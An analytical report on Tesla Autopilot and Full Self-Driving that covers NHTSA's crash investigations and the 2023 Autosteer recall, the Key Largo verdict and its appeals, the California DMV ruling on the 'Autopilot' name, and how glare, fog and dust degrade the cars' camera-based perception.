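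In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed Autopilot's faults, but let the misrepresentation claims proceed. He found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. He also allowed the family to rely on Musk's 2016 statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. The car was a 2014 model, but the judge reasoned that the later statement could still mislead the owner of a car that received software updates.

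The ruling addressed only whether the family's allegations could support a claim, not whether they were true. Tesla settled on confidential terms in 2026, less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October. A trial could have made the car's data public and shown when, if at all, the car detected the fire truck.

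## What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In April 2021, four months before it opened a formal investigation, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about nine crashes at emergency scenes and five others that it listed under inattentive drivers. Tesla had recently told the agency that it was working on better detection of parked emergency vehicles and had discussed changes to driver monitoring. NHTSA was already asking both what the car could detect and whether the driver was watching, but over the next three years it focused increasingly on the driver.

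### How the subject changed

NHTSA opened the formal investigation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. It covered an estimated 765,000 cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) describes plans to assess how Autopilot kept drivers engaged, how it detected and responded to objects, and where drivers could use it. The agency also sent questions to twelve other manufacturers about their Level 2 systems.

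On 8 June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars. It now wanted to know whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising. In August 2021, it had asked Tesla how the cars recognised flashing lights, cones and fire trucks parked at an angle. In August 2022, NHTSA (2022) made ten requests, none of which mentioned emergency scenes. It asked for Tesla's evidence for how long it let drivers keep their hands off the wheel, and asked what the cabin camera did. For each crash on an attached list, it also asked for any sign that the driver had used a "defeat device" to fool the system.

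The case covered just over two million cars and had a new title when NHTSA closed it on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the problem as controls that may be insufficient to prevent crashes "due to lack of driver engagement", and the description no longer mentions emergency vehicles.

### Sixteen crashes, with hands on the wheel

A close analysis of sixteen crashes explains much of this change. NHTSA began with the eleven on its initial list and removed one, in Laguna Beach, California, because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. It then added six, some involving trucks that protect road crews. All sixteen happened on controlled-access highways.

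In crashes with video, the first responder scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. But most cars gave a collision warning only just before impact, and emergency braking activated in about half. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, so a driver who had relied on it until then had almost no chance to take over.

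The investigation included these crashes despite the late handover. In its letters to Tesla, NHTSA defined a relevant crash as one in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

In the eleven crashes with driver data, the cars had recorded hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. The Culver City crash was presumably not among them, because that car's sensor had detected no hands for nearly four minutes.

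Most of these drivers had also been meeting the car's requirements for driver engagement. NHTSA wrote that nine of the eleven cars gave no driver-engagement alerts "until the last minute preceding the collision" (repeated in Claims Journal, 2023). Those nine drivers probably received no alerts in the last minute either, because NHTSA also wrote that only two drivers had received one within five minutes of the crash. Four of the nine had received none since they last switched Autopilot on.

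The drivers had mostly done what the system required and still failed to respond to a scene in front of them. This made it harder for Tesla to argue that they had defied the system by ignoring its warnings. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought NHTSA had come close to saying that Tesla's monitoring was defective. He told Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, that a driver can easily keep a hand on the wheel while paying no attention to the driving.

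The data cannot show why the drivers didn't react. Some may have been looking away, and others may have seen the emergency vehicles but expected the car to brake. An eye-tracking camera could catch a driver who looks away, but not one who is watching the road and trusts the car too much. Walker Smith similarly said that drivers can pass the camera checks in other manufacturers' cars by looking forward without taking in the road.

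NHTSA also reviewed 191 crashes of all kinds in which someone had reported a Tesla driver-assistance feature in use. It removed 85 because other vehicles or outside factors had caused them or there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who did not intervene or did so ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be using the feature on roads or in conditions where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, such as rain or ice. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of these the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence than the eleven emergency-scene crashes, since a startled driver may grab the wheel at the last moment.

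NHTSA concluded that a driver's misuse of a system "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. The agency had applied a similar principle after the Williston crash, when it accepted that Tesla's countermeasures addressed any unreasonable risk. NHTSA now had evidence that drivers could comply with those countermeasures and still not respond to a hazard.

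### From 956 reports to 467 crashes

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, it examined video, event data recorders, logs and other records in depth. Tesla reported the other 510 under the Standing General Order between August 2022 and August 2023. For these, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

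| NHTSA's category | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Insufficient evidence | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
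| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA kept the 467 crashes in the top three rows and excluded the other 489. It did not publish a list showing how it classified each crash, so readers can't tell whether it counted the Delray Beach crash as a frontal collision or excluded it because the truck driver had failed to give way.

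In 111 crashes, the driver moved the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, but TACC kept the car at speed. The car then drifted out of its lane, apparently without the driver realising that it had stopped steering. In the first batch, 43 of the 55 cars crashed within five seconds of the override.

NHTSA seems to have added the slippery-road crashes later. In December 2023, Digital Dealer reported that the agency had focused on 322 Autopilot crashes, which is the sum of the frontal collisions and the cancelled-Autosteer crashes. The total of 467 appeared the following April.

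The 211 frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. NHTSA also attributes 49 injuries to the 211 crashes, but its table gives that number for only the first 143 and has no injury column for the other 68. If those 68 crashes injured people at the same rate, the total would be about 23 higher.

Frontal collisions made up 32 per cent of the first batch but only 13 per cent of the second. NHTSA wrote that both batches led to similar conclusions and did not explain the difference. Tesla's software may have improved. The difference could also come from how the agency learned about crashes. Companies did not have to report them before mid-2021, so the agency was more likely to hear about serious collisions.

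The 211 crashes also involved much more than trailers and emergency vehicles. In March 2023, for example, a 2022 Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### How long drivers could have seen the hazard

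For 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the first batch, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The distances below are how far a car travels in that time at 65 mph.

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 953 feet or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 477 to 953 feet |
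| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 191 to 477 feet |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 191 feet |

A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g needs about 3.4 seconds' warning to stop short of a stationary obstacle, or about 4.4 seconds if the reaction takes 2.5. An attentive driver at that speed could have stopped in the 59 crashes with at least five seconds of visibility. The 42 crashes with two to five seconds are harder to judge, because some drivers would have had room to stop and others could only have slowed down or steered away. In the remaining eight, braking would mostly have reduced the force of the impact. NHTSA allows for this by describing the 211 as crashes that an attentive driver had time to "avoid or mitigate."

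The drivers' actions support NHTSA's view that they were not engaged. In 135 crashes where it could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. After the Williston crash, NHTSA had called distractions of seven seconds or more uncommon, but in 19 of these crashes the hazard had been visible for at least ten seconds.

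These figures don't show that Autopilot made the drivers inattentive. People driving unaided also hit vehicles they had plenty of time to see, and NHTSA did not measure a comparable group of them. NHTSA also excluded crashes in which another vehicle was at fault. This probably removed many in which a car suddenly cut in front of the Tesla, and so raised the share with long visibility. NHTSA had too little data on 34 of the 143 collisions to measure how long the hazard was visible. A vehicle may also be visible before it is recognisable as a hazard, as the truck waiting to turn at Williston was.

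If a driver could see a hazard for ten seconds, the car's forward cameras could presumably see it for much of that time too. NHTSA published no figures for when the software first detected each hazard, so the analysis can't separate crashes in which the car detected nothing from those in which it detected the hazard too late. NHTSA wrote that the outcome was often severe when the driver was disengaged and Autopilot encountered something it couldn't detect or plan for. It found crashes with late or no evasive action across every version of Tesla's hardware, so new sensors had not eliminated the problem. Without the mileage for each version, NHTSA's figures can't show whether new sensors had reduced it.

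### Comparison with other manufacturers

After the Williston crash, NHTSA had compared Tesla with other manufacturers and found Tesla's emergency braking in line with the state of the art. This time, it used the manufacturers' answers and its own tests of their cars to compare how the systems shared the driving with a person. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with what it called permissive operating capabilities.

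Part of the difference was in the steering. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted, and enough force switched Autosteer off. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The design may also help explain the 111 crashes after accidental overrides, since a system that resumed steering might have brought the car back into its lane.

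NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had left out of its inquiry after the Williston crash. It said the name could give drivers the idea that they were not in control, whereas other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the system work together.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's choices had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency said Autopilot was easy to switch on and could steer, brake and accelerate with relatively few limits. This gave drivers confidence in the system, and its checks on their attention were too weak to correct that confidence.

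This explanation of how drivers behaved at emergency scenes is plausible, but NHTSA based it more on judgement than on measurement. It did not name the other systems it tested, publish scores for them, or report a survey of what Tesla drivers believed their cars could do. The evidence that the hands-on-wheel check failed is stronger, because it comes from the cars' records.

### What the crash data leave out

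Tesla learns of many crashes through telematics, the data that its cars send over the mobile network. This works only if the car has a connection and the crash has not damaged the antenna. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data for crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the device that lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian. In national data for 2021, only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telematics.

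The missing crashes include severe ones as well as minor ones, because a violent impact is more likely to destroy the equipment that would report it. In 2026, a letter published by Senator Markey's office warned that Tesla's data on FSD might undercount some of the most serious crashes for this reason. Tesla's reports could also be late. Companies generally had to report crashes within one or five days of learning of them, but Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed. If the fault already existed in 2023, NHTSA could have missed some crashes when it compiled its set of 956.

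Even so, Tesla may have known about more of its crashes than other manufacturers knew about theirs, because most of the companies NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report a crash. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of more than 2,600 Level 2 crashes reported in the United States, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*, but NHTSA cautioned that Tesla also had the largest fleet of such cars. The total is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Autopilot is compared with other systems. In its comparison, NHTSA examined the circumstances of the crashes as well as the report counts.

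To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need a reasonably complete count of crashes with Autopilot on and the number of miles driven with it on. In August 2022 it asked Tesla for the mileage, and the following July it asked for an update (NHTSA, 2023). Tesla answered within weeks, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2023) shows that Tesla asked to keep the entire response confidential, so no public version exists. Tesla had asked for the same treatment for its answers in October 2021 (Carrier Management, 2021). Outsiders cannot check the mileage figures, and even NHTSA, which has them, wrote that gaps in the telematics left the actual crash rate uncertain.

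NHTSA set aside 131 crashes, four of them fatal, because it had too little evidence. Some may have belonged with the 467, so NHTSA reported "at least" 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role.

NHTSA still found a defect. It relied on a repeated pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, and it did not need to show that Autopilot crashed more often than people driving unaided. Its finding therefore does not establish whether Autopilot was more or less dangerous than ordinary driving.

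### Tesla's response

Tesla said little in public during the investigation. It had disbanded its press office and did not respond when Shepardson, a Reuters reporter, asked for comment in June 2022. Tesla stated its position in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the notice it filed to start the recall. NHTSA and Tesla met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023 to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and a possible recall. On 5 December, Tesla agreed to a recall "in the interest of resolving" the case, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

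In the notice, Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also stressed that the driver operates the car and must stay attentive and ready to intervene. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". Their conclusions about the controls did align, but Tesla had expressly rejected NHTSA's reasoning. Tesla did not say whether it disputed the crash counts, the visibility times or the view that Autopilot's design had encouraged the misuse.

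## The 2023 Autosteer recall and the dispute over the driver's part

Recall 23V-838, which Tesla filed on 12 December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars and every version of Autosteer released up to then. Tesla sent the remedy over the air, starting with software version 2023.44.30. The update changed how the cars monitored and warned their drivers, but did not improve their ability to detect a trailer crossing the road or a fire truck parked in the lane.

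### The defect as Tesla described it

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) identifies the defect as the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls, which might not be enough to prevent misuse. A driver might stop taking responsibility for the car and be unready to intervene. A driver might also fail to notice that Autosteer was working in conditions it could not handle well, or that it had switched off, as apparently happened in 111 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

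Tesla gave no cause for the defect. It estimated that all the recalled cars had it, but had found only nine possibly related warranty claims from July 2021 to September 2023. Warranty claims are a poor measure of this problem because a driver who expects too much of Autosteer has no broken part to report.

The notice also says that Tesla designed the basic version of Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but the recall still let drivers use it on other roads. Tesla had earlier told the NTSB that Autopilot was also safe on undivided roads if the driver paid attention.

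### What the update changed

Tesla's notice describes the remedy in general terms. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009*, a letter sent to Tesla on 6 May 2024, divides the remedy into five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| The driver does not notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. If the driver then overrides the steering by accident, TACC switches off too and the car slows noticeably |
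| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| The driver stops paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments of use |
| The driver stops paying attention later | A one-week suspension for repeated inattention |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, on the Model 3 and Model Y only |

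A driver can receive a strike by letting an alert escalate or by getting frequent warnings. After three strikes, Autopilot shuts off, which Tesla calls a strikeout. The one-week suspension follows three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera available.

Closer monitoring just after a driver switches on Autosteer might have helped at Delray Beach. Jeremy Banner crashed 9.9 seconds after switching it on, and the ordinary hands-off timer would not have warned him for about 25 seconds. The stricter checks near traffic controls would probably not have applied to him, because the stop sign at that junction faced the truck. The update also left Autopilot available on roads like US 441, although the NTSB had been asking Tesla since 2017 to restrict it to suitable roads.

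Larger alerts would have made little difference in the emergency-scene crashes that NHTSA examined. Most of those drivers had their hands on the wheel, so the cars had issued few alerts.

### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its engineering analysis, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. In nine of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Six cars lost grip on slippery roads, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer and left Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) running.

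The twenty crashes in four and a half months show that all three kinds of crash from the earlier investigation were still happening after the update. But NHTSA did not say how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, so it is impossible to tell whether they crashed less often than before.

NHTSA's vehicle research centre compared the warnings before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered for the post-update test. NHTSA reported that the testers could not identify any difference in when the sequence of warnings began. This suggests that any improvement in timing depended on the camera, so cars without one may have gained little. The test did not measure how well the update worked when the camera had a clear view of the driver's face.

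NHTSA also objected that drivers could decline or undo part of the remedy. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had offered the setting to address accidental steering overrides, so owners who never turned it on remained exposed to the problem. The agency did not say whether the setting was on in the five cars that crashed after such overrides.

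Tesla had kept adjusting other parts of the remedy, changing how sensitive the monitoring is after activation and the period over which the car samples the driver's behaviour. In its letter, NHTSA does not say whether these changes made the check stricter or more lenient, but it asks Tesla to explain them.

Tesla had also released two related updates outside the recall. One aimed to reduce crashes in which a car aquaplaned, and the other concerned high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It now asked why Tesla had left the fixes out and whether the company intended to file another recall, much as it had about the emergency-light update in 2021.

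Answers to other questions in the letter would have allowed a proper test of the remedy. NHTSA asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants and whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the changes would prevent. Most of the answers were due on 1 July 2024, and NHTSA (2024) extended the deadline for one question to 28 August.

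NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since then. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, as having received the update by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether drivers with the update watch the road any better, which the query was meant to determine.

### Whether it is enough to tell drivers to watch

Tesla and the two federal agencies agree that the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road and that some drivers don't, but they disagree about who should deal with this. Tesla holds that the driver operates the car and that the company instructs drivers in the manual and on the screen. In its view, a driver who has been told to watch the road and looks at a phone instead has made a choice, and is better placed than a distant manufacturer to prevent the crash.

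The NTSB has held since the Williston crash that a design that lets drivers disengage from driving contributes to the resulting crashes. NHTSA took longer to reach a similar view, concluding in *EA22002 Close Resume* that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. On this view, the manufacturer knows that some of its customers will stop watching the road, and it can change the design for all of them at once.

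The driver's responsibility depends heavily on whether inattention is a choice, and research on automation suggests that often it isn't, or not entirely. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in an experiment published in 1993 as *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed.

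Some volunteers used automation that was equally reliable throughout, while others used automation that alternated between more and less reliable periods. The first group caught only about a third of the faults the automation missed, and the second caught about four-fifths. When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they did well with either system.

The people who missed the faults had other work to do, and nothing in the automation's behavior had given them a reason to keep checking it. They had not disobeyed an instruction. Autopilot is more like the consistent system, because it can handle ordinary highway traffic in much the same way for hours. The experiment also suggests why a driver using a phone monitors Autopilot less well than one with nothing else to look at.

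However, the experiment does not settle the argument about Tesla. Its participants were watching gauges in a laboratory, whereas a driver who misses a fault at 70 mph can die. The experiment also measured lapses by people who were trying to do the task, and some drivers in Tesla crashes were plainly not trying, including one whose conduct a Miami jury had to consider.

### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, an undivided rural road with one lane each way. He dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

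TACC held the car to 45 mph on a road like this, so McGee had his foot on the accelerator to go faster. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides agreed that he never pressed the pedal by more than 20 per cent, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled the system's speed control and automatic emergency braking.

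About 66 seconds before the crash, the screen displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autosteer kept steering, and he received no further alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut off and displayed a visual alert. The car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and stopping from 62 mph takes nearly 130 feet even at 1 g. McGee was looking at the floor, but even a driver watching the road would have had only about a quarter of a second to brake in time to stop.

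Detection had been the main failure at Williston, but here the Model S detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It neither sounded a warning nor applied the emergency brakes. If Tesla is right about how the system worked, McGee's foot on the accelerator may explain why the car did not brake. It less obviously explains why there was no collision warning, since a chime would not have interfered with anything he was doing. However, Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, had not firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

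McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and he knew the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. But he testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. A driver can know he is responsible and still misunderstand what the car will do, and a general instruction to stay attentive may not correct that misunderstanding.

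McGee's car recorded 23 strikeouts for inattention in the three months he owned it, about one every four days. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his use of the system.

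In the 2023 recall, Tesla introduced a suspension aimed at drivers like him. If the count carried over between trips, he would have lost Autopilot for a week after five strikeouts, and he could not have restored it by restarting the car. This shows that a stronger response to repeated misuse was possible through software, though it does not prove that the 2019 design was defective.

### The verdict and the appeals

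According to Quimbee, the plaintiffs alleged three design defects: drivers could escape a strikeout by shifting into park and back, Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, and the car did not warn or brake for obstacles it had detected. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial. In June 2025, she dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go to a jury. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she did not think McGee's careless driving automatically made him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that drivers might find it hard to identify the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

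Tesla's best argument was about causation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the plaintiffs' experts accepted that confining Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. One of them, Mary Cummings, conceded that he might have reached for the phone anyway. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer a curving road by hand has a stronger reason to look up. Autosteer removed much of that reason, though nobody can say how much difference this made to McGee.

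On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of its third of the $129 million in compensation (about $42.6 million) and all of the $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, 2025). McGee was not a defendant at trial and did not have to pay his share.

Tesla responded by blaming McGee alone. In a statement reproduced by Cases of Note (2025), it said he had been driving too fast and that pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. The second claim goes further than the facts the parties had agreed on. Pressing the pedal had overridden the speed limit Autopilot imposed, but Autosteer was still steering, which allowed him to take his eyes off the road for so long.

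Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. That is a fair reading, although the jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as Tesla while rejecting the idea that his fault excused the company. The verdict is weaker evidence about any particular feature of Autopilot, because the jury could have relied on any of several theories of Tesla's liability.

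How far the driver pressed the accelerator could matter in later cases. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) compares the Key Largo crash with a more recent one on a surface street, in which the driver reportedly pressed the accelerator all the way down. A driver who does that has taken much fuller control of the car's speed than McGee had, which gives Tesla a stronger defence.

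Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). On 29 August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries, and that the company had given extensive warnings. It also objected that the jury had heard statements by Elon Musk and evidence about other crashes that the company considered too different from this one.

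Tesla challenged the punitive damages partly by citing the Florida appeal court's ruling in the Banner case, which had set a very high bar for them. As a fallback, it argued that state law capped them at three times the compensation it owed, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limited them to no more than the compensation itself. It also argued that the jury's total compensation award of $129 million should be cut to $69 million at most. If Tesla had won all these reductions but still carried a third of the fault, it would have owed about $46 million in all.

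Bloom refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal reports her view that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether companies can predict what a court will consider defective. That is hard to do from a verdict that covers several alleged faults at once.

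Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing and design had misled McGee about its safety. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still arguing in November 2026 that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash.

### The name "Autopilot"

NHTSA had criticised the name "Autopilot" in its 2024 findings, but the recall did not require Tesla to change it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could put pressure on Tesla because it licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. It accused Tesla of misleading customers in marketing that dated from May 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's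 seat".

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to the department's account, reprinted in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, the DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name.

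Tesla complied with the DMV's order. The Los Angeles Times article *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that the company stopped using the term "Autopilot" in California and had added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving. The DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend Tesla's sales. Its order concerned marketing, so it did not require Tesla to change or withdraw the software in cars that customers already owned.

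A new name may help future buyers more than it helps existing owners. McGee said his beliefs about Autopilot came from information on the car and probably from videos, including one in which drivers kept their hands off the wheel. He did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. After the crash, he testified that he had understood Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He was mistaken about its ability to stop for a parked car, and a more modest name would not necessarily have corrected that.

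In October 2026, Tesla dropped the Full Self-Driving name in Europe to help win regulators' approval for the software there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the new name is Tesla Assisted Driving and that Germany had called the old one misleading. In the United States, the software is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

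## Sun glare, fog and dust: the investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m., a 2021 Model Y running FSD hit the 4Runner and one of the two people who had got out, Johna Story, 71. She died at the scene. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* calls hers the first known pedestrian death tied to FSD.

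The Arizona police statement carried by KQED dates the crash to 27 November, while NHTSA dates it to 28 November. The time zone may explain the difference, because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs often use. A fuller version of the statement in azbikelaw's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* says the sun was in the driver's eyes, and the police did not charge the driver. By a rough calculation, the sun was about two degrees above the horizon, so a driver facing the sun would see a distant car close to it.

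Bloomberg obtained the Tesla's video of the crash. According to Carscoops, low, direct sunlight obscured the road leading up to the scene, although there were signs that something was wrong. Story was directing traffic because of the earlier collision, in which glare had also impaired drivers' vision. Her family sued Tesla, which settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

Nothing hid the trailer at Williston, but the software had no category for the side of a trailer. At Rimrock, sun glare may have removed much of the information any software would have needed.

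### How glare, fog and dust spoil an image

Each pixel of a camera sensor can collect only so much light before it saturates, and any brighter light comes out the same white. A low sun saturates the area of the image around it, and light scattering inside the lens spreads a paler haze over the rest. The camera can shorten its exposure to keep detail in the bright area, but then a shaded car or a person in dark clothes may become indistinguishable from noise.

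Fog droplets scatter light from a vehicle out of the camera's view and scatter daylight into it, so the vehicle fades towards the grey of the fog as distance increases. The contrast left at distance *d* is roughly e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. With 50 metres of visibility, a vehicle keeps 22 per cent of its contrast at 25 metres and 0.25 per cent at 100 metres, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary 256-level image.

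Airborne dust scatters light in the same way but less evenly, so a gust can hide a stretch of road that was visible a second earlier. Dust can also settle on the glass and block part of the view (occlusion) even after the air clears. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the car sometimes fails to detect it.

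NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness do not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Glare is a borderline case because, according to the agency, adjusting the exposure may be enough.

### Knowing when the view is gone

When the software detects no vehicle ahead, the road may be empty, or sun glare, fog or dust may be obscuring the cameras' view. Degradation detection should distinguish between these cases. It has to identify when the camera images have become unreliable, then warn the driver or slow the car while there is still room to stop.

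A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* while the driver reacts for *t* seconds, then *v*²/2*a* while braking at rate *a*. It can stop within the visible distance *D* only if *vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*. With 50 metres of visibility, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.7 g, the highest safe speed is about 18 metres per second, or 40 mph. At that speed, the car travels 27 metres before the brakes come on and 23 metres while braking.

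| Visibility | Highest safe speed, 1.5 seconds to react | Highest safe speed, 2.5 seconds to react |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 24 mph | 18 mph |
| 50 metres | 40 mph | 32 mph |
| 100 metres | 63 mph | 53 mph |
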